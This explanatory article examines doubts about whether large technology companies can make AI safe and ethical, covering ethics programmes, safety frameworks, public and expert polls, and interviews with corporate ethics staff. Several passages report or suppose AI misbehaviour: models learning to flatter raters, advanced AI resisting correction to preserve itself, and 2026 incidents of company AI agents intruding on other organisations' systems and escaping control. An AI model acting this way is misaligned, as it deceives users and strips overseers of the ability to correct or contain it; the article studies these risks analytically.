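# Doubts about whether large companies can make AI safe and ethical

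## What exactly do the sceptics doubt?

Large technology companies build most of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they also do much of the work meant to keep those systems safe and ethical. They publish principles, employ ethics and safety teams, review products before release and pay for research into making AI behave as intended. Many members of the public, many experts and some of the companies' own staff doubt that these efforts can succeed. Some think the companies are pretending, others think managers overrule the honest people inside them, and others think nobody yet knows how to make AI safe and ethical.

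### What the companies do

An AI ethics programme is the set of principles, boards, teams and reviews a company uses to try to keep its AI products fair and socially acceptable. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a large one. Since 2019, an internal rulebook called the Responsible AI Standard has turned the company's general principles into requirements for product teams. Before releasing a new feature, a team works out what could go wrong, measures the risk, adds safeguards and then goes through a review. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 such reviews of generative AI products and features, which produce text, images or other content. It also held more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses", its category for certain high-impact cases.

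Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits its developers intend. This takes research because a modern model learns its behaviour from examples and rewards during training, rather than having developers write it line by line. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard technique, people rate a model's answers, the ratings become a reward signal, and training adjusts the model towards the kinds of answers that receive a high reward.

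A rating is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, calls this problem goal misspecification. If raters tend to like answers that agree with them, the model may learn to flatter them where the developer wanted the truth. Alignment researchers look for ways to detect and close such gaps. Even if they succeed, a company could align a model perfectly with its own wishes and still sell an unethical product, because, as the report notes, "alignment" can refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

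A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Under most frameworks, the company applies certain protections if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how this worked for Gemini 3. The company's Frontier Safety Framework lists "Critical Capability Levels" in areas such as cyberattacks and the manipulation of users. These are thresholds at which a model could pose severe risks unless someone mitigates them. Google tested Gemini 3 against the thresholds, gave outside bodies early access, and published its reasons for judging the model safe to release. The approval itself came from inside the company, where a review forum decides on model launches.

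The "then" half of the policy can be drastic on paper. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it meets a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. The promise appears in its filing for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a scheme for AI developers to describe how they manage risk. Anthropic, another frontier company (one that trains the most capable models), first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such documents in 2025. A few jurisdictions have begun to write some of these practices into law, but most of the practices remain voluntary.

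### From unfair outcomes to loss of control

The ethics programmes of the late 2010s formed in response to harms that were already evident, namely biased decisions, invasions of privacy and verdicts that nobody could explain. The two main academic conferences on AI ethics both date from 2018. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) characterise this tradition by its concern with injustice and tangible harm. They contrast it with AI safety, which mostly tries to anticipate risks from AI systems' capabilities. People in the two fields share some concerns, such as secrecy and weak governance, but often work separately.

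The later work centres on loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Misalignment is one possible cause, because a capable system with the wrong goals might resist correction. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even writers who discuss the danger at length seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose some control to AI that is far from superintelligent.

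A single company can do both generations of work. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard dates from 2019. Its separate Frontier Governance Framework, which covers the most advanced models, dates from February 2025, and an update in early 2026 clarified how the company tracks loss of control. Outside the companies, the two subjects have become more separate. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition left these to others and narrowed its focus to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

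The difference between work on bias and work on keeping AI under human control matters mainly because the two produce different kinds of evidence. An auditor can compare the errors a hiring system already in use makes for men and women. Nobody can run a similar audit on an AI system that has escaped all human control, so researchers have to infer from tests on current models how future ones will behave. A company's good record on bias is therefore weak evidence that it can control future AI, and a bad record does not prove that alignment is impossible.

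### Sincerity, authority and feasibility

Sceptics have three kinds of doubt. The first is about sincerity, or whether a company means what it says about ethics and safety. The second is about authority, or whether the people in the company who do mean it have the power to change products. The third is about feasibility, or whether anyone, however well-meaning and powerful, knows how to make the product safe or fair.

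Corvane, an invented company, sells software that ranks job applicants. Its chief executive sincerely wants the rankings to be fair and hires ten specialists to make sure they are. They find that the software marks down people with gaps in their careers, many of them mothers, and ask for a two-month delay to fix it. But the head of sales has promised the product to a customer by Friday. The software ships unfixed, despite the chief executive's sincerity, because the specialists have no authority to stop a release.

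Suppose instead that the specialists have a veto and use it. The engineers delete the career gaps from the data, but the software still marks down the same people because it can infer the gaps from graduation dates and job titles. Six months later the team has no version that works, and its members still disagree about how to measure whether a ranking is fair. In this case Corvane has the good will and the power to fix the software, but it lacks a method.

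In the last variant, Corvane's chief executive cares only about headlines, but a large customer insists on the veto and the fault turns out to be easy to repair. Corvane's product is then the fairest of all the variants. So a company can produce a good result at a given time without being sincere. Sincerity matters more for predicting what happens once the customer stops insisting.

Each doubt calls for its own evidence. Public statements are weak evidence of sincerity, because a cynical company and an earnest one would publish much the same principles. Money spent, sales forgone, and a launch delayed when a rival was about to release something are better evidence, as are internal documents that match or contradict the public line. A poll is useful for measuring how many people distrust a company, but it cannot show whether they are right.

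Evidence that an ethics or safety team has authority would be a decision that changed because the team objected. Interviews with staff help, as do records of who can block a release and how often they have done so. In some cases, a group's formal position is enough to settle the question. The external ethics council that Google announced in 2019, for example, was advisory, so it could make recommendations but not binding decisions. Counts of activity are harder to interpret. Microsoft's 2,500 reviews show that a process runs on a large scale, which a list of principles would not show, but the total does not show how many products changed as a result.

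Whether AI can be made safe and ethical is mostly a technical question. The relevant evidence is whether a method works, keeps working on stronger models and in unfamiliar situations, and gives results that people outside the company can reproduce. Expert opinion carries some weight where experiments can't settle the question. A chief executive's good character is not evidence that a method will work.

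The right response depends on which doubts are justified. If a company is insincere, a law with penalties might make it keep its promises. If its safety team is powerless, a binding veto might help. But if no one knows how to make the system safe and ethical, neither measure would provide a method, and the choice is between more research and not building the system.

### The critics' vocabulary

Four terms recur in these arguments, and none of them lines up neatly with a single doubt.

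Ethics washing means advertising ethical commitments that do not constrain what the company does. The Carnegie Council, a New York ethics institute, compares it to greenwashing and stresses the insincerity of feigning ethical concern to look better. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) instead stresses the failure to turn principles into regular practice. By that standard, the first Corvane is also guilty if it advertised its fairness, even though its chief executive meant every word. A common form of ethics washing is the symbolic ethics office, which advertises an influence over products that it does not have.

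Safetywashing means presenting ordinary product or capability work as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safetywashing* why it is hard to spot. A more capable model makes fewer random mistakes, so it looks safer, but it could also do more harm in the wrong hands. A company can therefore train a bigger model, score better on a safety test and announce an advance in safety, perhaps without noticing that it has mistaken capability for safety.

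Decoupling occurs when an organisation adopts a formal policy but its daily work goes on unchanged. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, illustrate it with a school whose principal introduces a policy to improve teaching but is seldom in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. They also describe a subtler version, in which people follow the policy but it has little connection with the intended outcome. The first version is usually a problem of authority, while the second may well be a problem of feasibility. Ali and colleagues consider AI ethics a likely case of the second, partly because its results are so hard to measure. Decoupling can also arise without bad intent, and *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* points out that it can grow from the bottom up, where staff have vague roles, few resources and incentives that conflict with the policy.

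Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. It can undermine government intervention, the obvious remedy for the other failures. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology moves fast, resources are concentrated, and regulators know much less than the companies and turn to them for expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the process need not be corrupt.

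### Long shots

Some of the efforts that attract most scepticism are ones whose own backers expect they may fail. "Long shot" is a convenient description for these and not an established term in AI research or policy. It applies here to an attempt with three marks:

- **High cost.** The attempt takes a large amount of money, skilled staff or compute, the computing power that companies use to train, run and study AI models. A cheap pilot project does not qualify, however unlikely it is to work.
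- **Low odds, admitted by the backers.** The people paying for the attempt or leading it concede that it may well fail. If they promise success and only outsiders are doubtful, it is an ordinary disputed project.
- **High stakes.** Failure, or not trying, could bring serious harm to people well beyond the company. A risky product launch that can hurt only shareholders falls outside.

OpenAI's Superalignment team, to which the company pledged a fifth of its computing power, is the obvious candidate.

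The argument for a long shot is based on expected value. On a simple account, an attempt that costs $C$ and has a probability $p$ of averting a loss worth $L$ is worth making when $pL > C$. If an attempt costs $2 billion and has a 5% chance of averting a loss of $1 trillion, its expected benefit is $50 billion, so it looks like a bargain even though it will probably fail. Backers who admit to poor odds are therefore not contradicting themselves, and the admission is no sign of bad faith.

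However, this calculation depends heavily on the estimated chance of success. If the chance is 0.1% rather than 5%, the expected benefit drops to $1 billion, half the cost, and for a problem nobody has solved before there may be no good way to tell which figure is closer. The people who supply the estimate often want the project to go ahead. The formula also compares the attempt with doing nothing, but a frontier company can usually choose not to build the system that makes the attempt necessary. From outside, a sincere attempt that was unlikely to succeed and failed can look a lot like a sham, since neither produces a solution. Checking whether the company really provided the money, people and compute it had promised can distinguish the two.

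## How many people doubt the companies, and do experts agree with them?

About six in ten US adults have little or no confidence that American companies will develop and use AI responsibly. A little over half of the AI experts surveyed in 2024 gave the same answer. Experts agree far less about how dangerous AI is. One group's typical estimate of the chance that it will wipe out or permanently disempower humanity is 5%, and another's is 25%. Surveys about the danger seldom ask how much company safety work reduces it, so neither figure measures experts' confidence in the companies.

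### Public distrust

The most reliable figure on public opinion comes from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. Pew recruits the panel mainly by drawing home addresses at random, so respondents did not sign up because of strong feelings about AI. When asked how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", 8% said a great deal or quite a bit, 25% said some, 38% said not too much and 21% said none. In total, 59% had little or no confidence, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. The total was also 59% in August 2024, and no single answer changed by more than two points between the two surveys.

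Over the same period, the share of adults who use AI chatbots rose from a third to about half (the wording of that question changed slightly). Overall trust in the companies stayed the same even as more people used their products, so distrust evidently doesn't stop people from using AI.

The overall level of doubt about the companies held steady because Republicans became less doubtful while Democrats became more so (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the companies. By 2026, the figure had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats. Views of the government moved in the same directions, but further. The share with little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The presidency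 passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, which probably explains most of the change on government and perhaps some of the change on companies. Members of both parties were judging the same companies, so their answers at least partly reflect politics.

Overall, 67% of adults had little or no confidence in government regulation, up from 62% in 2024. Since 59% doubt the companies, at least a quarter of adults must doubt both, and the true share is probably much larger.

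In a later poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 74% of US adults had "not so much" trust or none at all in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none at all. The 74% is 15 points above Pew's February figure, but the two aren't directly comparable. Quinnipiac asked about trust in leaders, while Pew asked about confidence in companies and also offered "not sure" as an answer. Events between the two polls did give people reasons to become more distrustful. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, recounts that AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' computer systems, and that industry leaders had called for a slower pace. Still, any shift seems to have been modest, because the share of adults who told Quinnipiac they expected AI to do more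 harm than good in their daily lives was 53% in September, little changed from March.

In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The question is a weak test of what people would give up for safety, because most would not see a slowdown as a sacrifice. Pew had found in February that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly. The word "independent" also doesn't specify who would write the standards, which matters because two-thirds of the public doubt the government's ability to regulate.

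Wording also affects the answers on pace. Hendrix compares five national polls from 2026 and finds that between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down, depending on the question. Few people seem to want a permanent halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) gives as the main finding of a September poll that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down.

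Polls on trust in companies outside the United States are harder to compare. The polling firm Ipsos regularly asks people in about 30 countries, including the US, whether they trust companies that use AI to protect their personal data. In 2024, 47% did, down from 50% a year earlier. Trust was generally higher in South-East Asia than in Europe and North America, so the level of doubt in the American polls is not universal. However, the Ipsos question is narrower than Pew's because it covers only data protection, which is one part of responsible AI, and broader because it covers any company that uses AI, such as a bank with a chatbot. In many poorer countries, the firm's online samples are also more urban and better educated than the population.

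None of these polls separates doubts about sincerity, authority and feasibility, and any of the three could lead someone to answer "not too much" to Pew's question. People can also distrust a company's leaders without expecting alignment to fail. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. Aligning AI perfectly with a user's wishes would not address the first concern and might make it worse.

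### Experts on the companies

Pew also surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the US between August and October 2024, and published a comparison with the public in April 2025. It found the experts through lists of authors and speakers at AI conferences. Of these experts, 55% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 59% of the public. But 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public.

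This is probably the best evidence that experts share the public's doubt. The experts were mostly optimistic about AI, so general pessimism about the technology can't explain their distrust of the companies building it. Pew does not treat the group as representative of all AI experts, because there is no complete list of them to sample from. Pew also collected the answers before the incidents of 2026.

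An older survey came closer to asking whether company efforts would succeed. In the summer of 2020, Pew and Elon University asked technologists, business and policy leaders, researchers and activists whether most AI systems would follow ethical principles "focused primarily on the public good" by 2030. In the results Pew published in 2021, 68% of the 602 respondents said no and 32% said yes. Many of the pessimists argued that the main developers cared more about profit or social control, which is a doubt about sincerity. Others said that nobody agreed on what ethical AI would look like, which is closer to a doubt about feasibility. The sample was not random, because the organisers invited people they considered knowledgeable and counted whoever replied, so the 68% describes only those 602 people. The question also covered organisations of every kind, including governments, and not just large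 technology companies.

Specialists in other fields tend to doubt the institutions around the companies. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report how foreign policy experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expected the world to look in 2035. Only 5% thought domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with AI. Regulatory capture was among their main worries, and more than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. These respondents know more about governments than about machine learning, so their answers are better evidence about whether outside pressure will correct the companies than about whether alignment will work.

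People who work on AI safety full time make a more precise complaint. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from that field gave their views ahead of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting about threats to humanity's survival. In memos written for the meeting, attendees widely agreed that current safety frameworks and tests are necessary but not enough, and that voluntary commitments need stronger governance and independent oversight. They disagreed about how well alignment was going. Some thought the problem solvable, while others thought today's models were already misaligned in ways that would be disastrous in more capable ones.

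### Experts on the danger

Most expert surveys ask how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and readers can easily mistake the answers for judgments of the companies' safety work. Two researchers could both put the chance at 10% but disagree about whether the companies' alignment work helps. One might think the chance would be 40% without that work, while the other thinks it would still be 10%.

The longest-running survey series comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals since 2016. In 2023 it wrote to around 20,000 of them and 2,778 replied. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably permanent and severe was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question. About 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but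 nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts collected answers for the next round in 2024 and published them in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

Critics have attacked both the questions and the sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 findings soon after they came out. Critics often suspect that worried researchers were keener to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a fairly strong reply. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, the organisers paid people to respond, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The strongest evidence is that the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human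 machines, so people with a special interest in the danger can't have produced that result.

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted for its survey never answered, so their views are unknown. Researchers who consider all such forecasting silly might well have ignored the invitation, and there is no way to tell from the answers of those who did respond. AI Impacts also concedes that the estimates are unlikely to be reliable forecasts. They are still good evidence against the idea that hardly any AI researchers take the danger seriously.

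A larger survey, by a team at University College London (UCL), found less concern about AI. Tech Brew (2025) reports that the team surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Of these, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. The team also asked, "What worries you most about AI?", and UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that they are not. AI Impacts, which is not a neutral judge because it ran a rival survey, puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for its own.

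The two sets of results are compatible. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance when asked for a number may never bring it up unprompted, because misinformation or job losses seem nearer. The same person may also think that the benefits outweigh the risks. The UCL answers suggest that many researchers would judge a company's safety programme by how it handles present harms, whatever they think about distant ones.

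Survey results depend heavily on how people come to take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, with a question adapted from AI Impacts. The median answer before the event was about 50%. The answers from the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 fall between those of that audience and those of the researchers.

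| Who answered | How they came to answer | Median chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (AI Impacts) | Individual invitations to published authors, with the topic left vague | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Attending a summit on existential risk | 25%, before 2100 |
| Harvard audience (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) | Choosing to attend a public event | About 50% |

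Selection is only part of the explanation. The Harvard question had slightly different wording and offered ranges to choose from, and more than two years of rapid progress separated the first survey from the other two. Opinions also varied widely within each group. The safety leaders' answers ran from 5% to 95%. The AI researchers who got this version of the question averaged 16.2%, about three times their median, because a minority gave very high figures. But people generally go to a summit on existential risk because they already think the risk is serious. The 25% is useful for learning what the safety community believes, but it would be a mistake to quote it as the view of AI experts in general.

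National security professionals, who are at least somewhat removed from that community, are also worried. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 of them between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. About 87% worked or had worked for the US government. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but their answers varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%.

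Only one in four of them gave a probability of 10% or more to AI causing a global catastrophe by 2050. Since 87% gave at least that probability to AI escaping human control, most of the group must think this could well happen without leading to catastrophe. Of those who estimated the chance of catastrophe and also gave the highest chance they would accept, 61% put their estimate at or above that limit, so many must have set the limit quite low.

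One of the survey's questions comes close to the doubt about feasibility. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked whether operators could notice that an AI agent had exceeded its limits, step in and restore safe behaviour. Of the respondents, 26% said this would be difficult or impossible, and 48% said it depended entirely on implementation. The second answer suggests that many respondents think operators can keep control if they do the work properly, but the survey doesn't show whether they expect the companies to do so.

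The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, supported the survey financially. In a foreword, the think tank's chief executive and a retired general say the sample size was meant to guard against bias in either direction, but a bigger sample makes the averages steadier without making the respondents more typical. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* quotes the lead author as saying that the summer's incidents with frontier models escaping control came after the survey closed and would surely have influenced the results.

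*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey, reported in November of that year, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is closer to a judgement on the companies than a risk estimate is, because it implies that safety work isn't keeping up. But a researcher could trust every company and still want a slowdown because of the race between them.

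### Why experts disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from two views of what AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found that their opinions fell into two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People in the second see advanced AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself and may resist control.

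The clusters overlap more than that description suggests. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want somebody working on it.

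Field also asked how well people knew the ideas behind alignment research. About 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts, and Field concludes that safety advocates should explain the basics better. That may be right, but the unfamiliarity could equally be a result of the lack of worry, because people who find the danger implausible have little reason to study it. The most worried respondents, for their part, knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

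The sample limits how far these results can be generalized. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine-learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Only around ten respondents were safety researchers, most of whom Field reached through a single fellowship in Cambridge. Still, the groups differed widely. On a five-point scale, where 5 means strong agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Yet the industry respondents, who doubted the danger most, were the least inclined of the three groups to call safety work a waste of time.

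Experts' expectations also vary with where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews, held in August and September 2025, with 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may be better informed because they see unreleased systems, but they also work among people who expect rapid progress, and the interviews can't show which matters more. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems most capable at coding and research for their own internal use. If they are right, outside experts will more often have to judge the companies' safety work without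 access to the models it is supposed to control.

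## Do corporate ethics programmes change what gets built?

Corporate ethics programmes sometimes change what gets built. Internal reviews have led Microsoft to withdraw software that guessed people's emotions from their faces, and Google to turn down a project on lending. But people who do ethics work inside technology companies say that their influence depends on personal persuasion and that launch dates often take priority. Several well-known ethics teams have also lost their leaders or closed. The evidence that these teams lack authority is stronger than the evidence that the companies were insincere about ethics.

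### The case against ethical principles

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, makes the most sweeping criticism. Munn argues that the dozens of sets of AI principles published by governments, companies and professional bodies are meaningless, isolated and toothless. Words such as "fairness" and "sustainability" have no agreed meaning, so a company can define them to suit a product it has already planned. Engineers learn little ethics at university and then join an industry that largely ignores it, so a code written for one product doesn't change the culture around it. A company that breaks its own principles faces no penalty. Munn concludes that the principles do nothing meaningful to reduce the harm AI causes, and may even be dangerous because they use up money and expertise that could go to better work.

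These premises justify a narrower conclusion, that principles alone won't restrain a company that wants to ignore them. They leave open whether a company can define fairness for a particular product and give a reviewer the power to block it. Munn argues that turning principles into technical rules is very hard, because principles conflict with one another and each can take many technical forms. This is a doubt about feasibility, and it probably applies much more to some products than to others.

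The claim that principles crowd out better work is weaker. Munn's preferred alternatives include datasheets, which record how a dataset was collected and what it is suitable for, and model cards, which report how a model performs in different conditions and for different groups of people. Timnit Gebru was the lead author of the paper that proposed datasheets, Margaret Mitchell was the lead author of the one on model cards, and the two led Google's Ethical AI team. So at least some corporate spending on ethics went to people doing the kind of work Munn wants.

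Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) quotes the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger describing ethics washing as an attempt to "organise and cultivate ethical debates in order to delay, postpone, avoid" regulation. The reasoning is that binding laws would cost companies money and politicians tend to wait while experts debate, so companies gain by funding and prolonging the debate, even if every ethicist involved is sincere.

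Metzinger was drawing on his experience in a group of 52 experts that wrote AI ethics guidelines for the European Commission. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that half the members came from companies or their lobby groups and only four were experts in ethics. Metzinger and a colleague had to propose "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included scoring citizens and automatically identifying people by their faces. Industry members pressed the group to drop the term, and the guidelines published in April 2019 describe no principles as non-negotiable. Haggstrom (2019) had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out, and shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Metzinger nevertheless called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, in an article excerpted in the Business &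 Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*.

There is some evidence that the ethics debate delayed binding rules in Europe, though it did not prevent them. The same group was also due to recommend laws, but Klöver and Fanta report that it broke off that discussion in November 2018 for fear of finishing the guidelines late. This doesn't prove that anyone planned the delay. In 2024 the European Union passed its AI Act, which bans social scoring and restricts the police's use of live facial recognition.

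Metzinger also criticised the Technical University of Munich for taking $7.5 million from Facebook to found an AI ethics centre. Christoph Lütge, the centre's head, replied that it had no obligation to Facebook and that outcomes matter more than a company's motives. He is right that a company can fund useful work for bad reasons, but his reply needs evidence of good outcomes, and a funder can influence outcomes without giving orders. In *When There's no Fun in Funding*, Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues point out that researchers who depend on company money may study how to use a technology accountably but never ask whether anyone needs it.

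Outside advisers often defend taking part by saying that they can still do some good, or that someone else would do the job worse. Herzog and colleagues answer that this reasoning could justify helping with almost anything, so academics should agree on limits together. Shared limits would probably work better than individual ones. An adviser could avoid the problem alone by deciding beforehand when to resign, but a company loses little from one resignation because it can find another adviser.

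Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that ethics washing is on the rise but warns against the opposite mistake of "ethics bashing", which means treating moral philosophy itself as trivial because companies misuse it. Some critics see ethics as mere public relations, a substitute for political action, or ivory-tower theorising. Bietti sees it as a way of comparing policies, which critics can use to show that self-regulation is inadequate. Munn and Metzinger rely on ethics themselves when they say that companies ought to answer to the law. A failed ethics board therefore deserves criticism, but its failure is no reason to stop asking ethical questions.

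A programme can also fail without anyone planning it, when formal policy is decoupled from daily work. A technology company's core task is to release products, but outsiders press it to be fair, so it sets up a specialist unit to deal with the pressure and carries on releasing products much as before. Sociological research on decoupling suggests that such a unit will have little connection to the rest of the company, and that there will be repeated small reforms instead of one lasting change.

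### Launch dates, metrics and personal risk

Ali and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, interviewed 25 people to find out what happens inside the companies. Most interviewees worked, or had worked, on responsible AI at technology and consulting companies with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. Four were machine-learning staff without an ethics role. Ali and colleagues call the ethics staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had little formal power and had to win support for their work person by person.

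Most of the ethics teams' colleagues were friendly, and interviewees described engineers who were happy to help and agreed with the aims. The difficulty came from managers and executives. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it interfered with someone's product launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, so an ethics specialist who wanted to relabel a biased dataset might have to persuade them to pay for it from the project's budget. Managers resisted recommendations that were likely to delay the launch.

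The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed said that reviews went well when a team consulted them while the product was still an idea. But teams often came to them after training the model, when any large change meant a scramble before the deadline. Some staff coped by presenting ethical faults as faults in quality. One, called Kate in the study, very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and told them she was there to help them make a better product.

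Companies also judged teams by "North Star" metrics, the few numbers that everyone has to improve, such as revenue or monthly users. An intern called James worked at a company that depended on user engagement, on a team that had to find evidence that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restraining it. He never saw evidence that strong while there, and without it the company kept favouring engagement. Harm to engagement showed up quickly in the figures, but harm to society was hard to measure at all.

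Some of the obstacles were small examples of the doubt about feasibility and had little to do with will or power. When ethics staff gave engineers a tool for comparing a model's performance across groups of people, the engineers asked what score they needed to reach, 80% or 85%. Often there was no clear answer in law or research, and a veto would not have provided one.

Frequent reorganisations then broke up the personal relationships on which the work depended. James had three bosses in three months. Many product managers may not have known whom to ask. Ali and colleagues used their own networks to contact ten product managers at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but the result is what we would expect from decoupling.

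The burden of objecting fell on individuals. Companies promoted people for meeting launch dates and improving metrics, so someone who held up a product could damage their career. An interviewee called Dave had started AI ethics work at his company but left because he expected to be the one who found a problem just before or after a launch, and to have no protection if he reported it. Staff from marginalised backgrounds felt this pressure more often. Many had experienced discrimination and felt they had to speak up, and some met open hostility when they did.

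These interviews help explain how ethics work fails, but they can't show how often ethics staff succeed. People with different jobs at different companies described the same obstacles, which would exist even if every chief executive were sincere. However, the researchers contacted more than 150 people and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements, so the 25 who took part may be unusually unhappy or unusually willing to take risks. The companies are also anonymous, so readers can't check a particular story against what the company released.

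The study also supports a defence of weak programmes. Ethics staff did get changes made, though inconsistently, by finding allies and reframing problems. A company without such staff would have had nobody to do this. A few interviewees worked under a stronger system and mostly liked it. Under that system, every product was assessed at the start and a committee had to approve any "sensitive use". A weak programme can grow into a stronger one, although a company can also use it as a reason to go no further.

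### Do written rules change developers' choices?

Munn cites an experiment to show that written principles have little effect on developers. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, and showed them a short version of the code. Everyone then chose what they would do in 11 dilemmas, such as whether to copy data to a personal hard drive to work at home.

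The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any of the dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write software that evaded a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

The result is weaker evidence against ethics codes than it looks. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured what a detailed code adds to a general appeal. With around 50 professionals in each group, the researchers could reliably detect an effect only if the code changed roughly a quarter of the answers to a dilemma. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that more participants might have produced a significant result, and that they measured what people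 said they would do, not what they did. In other professions, several studies have found that codes reduce unethical decisions, while others have found no effect.

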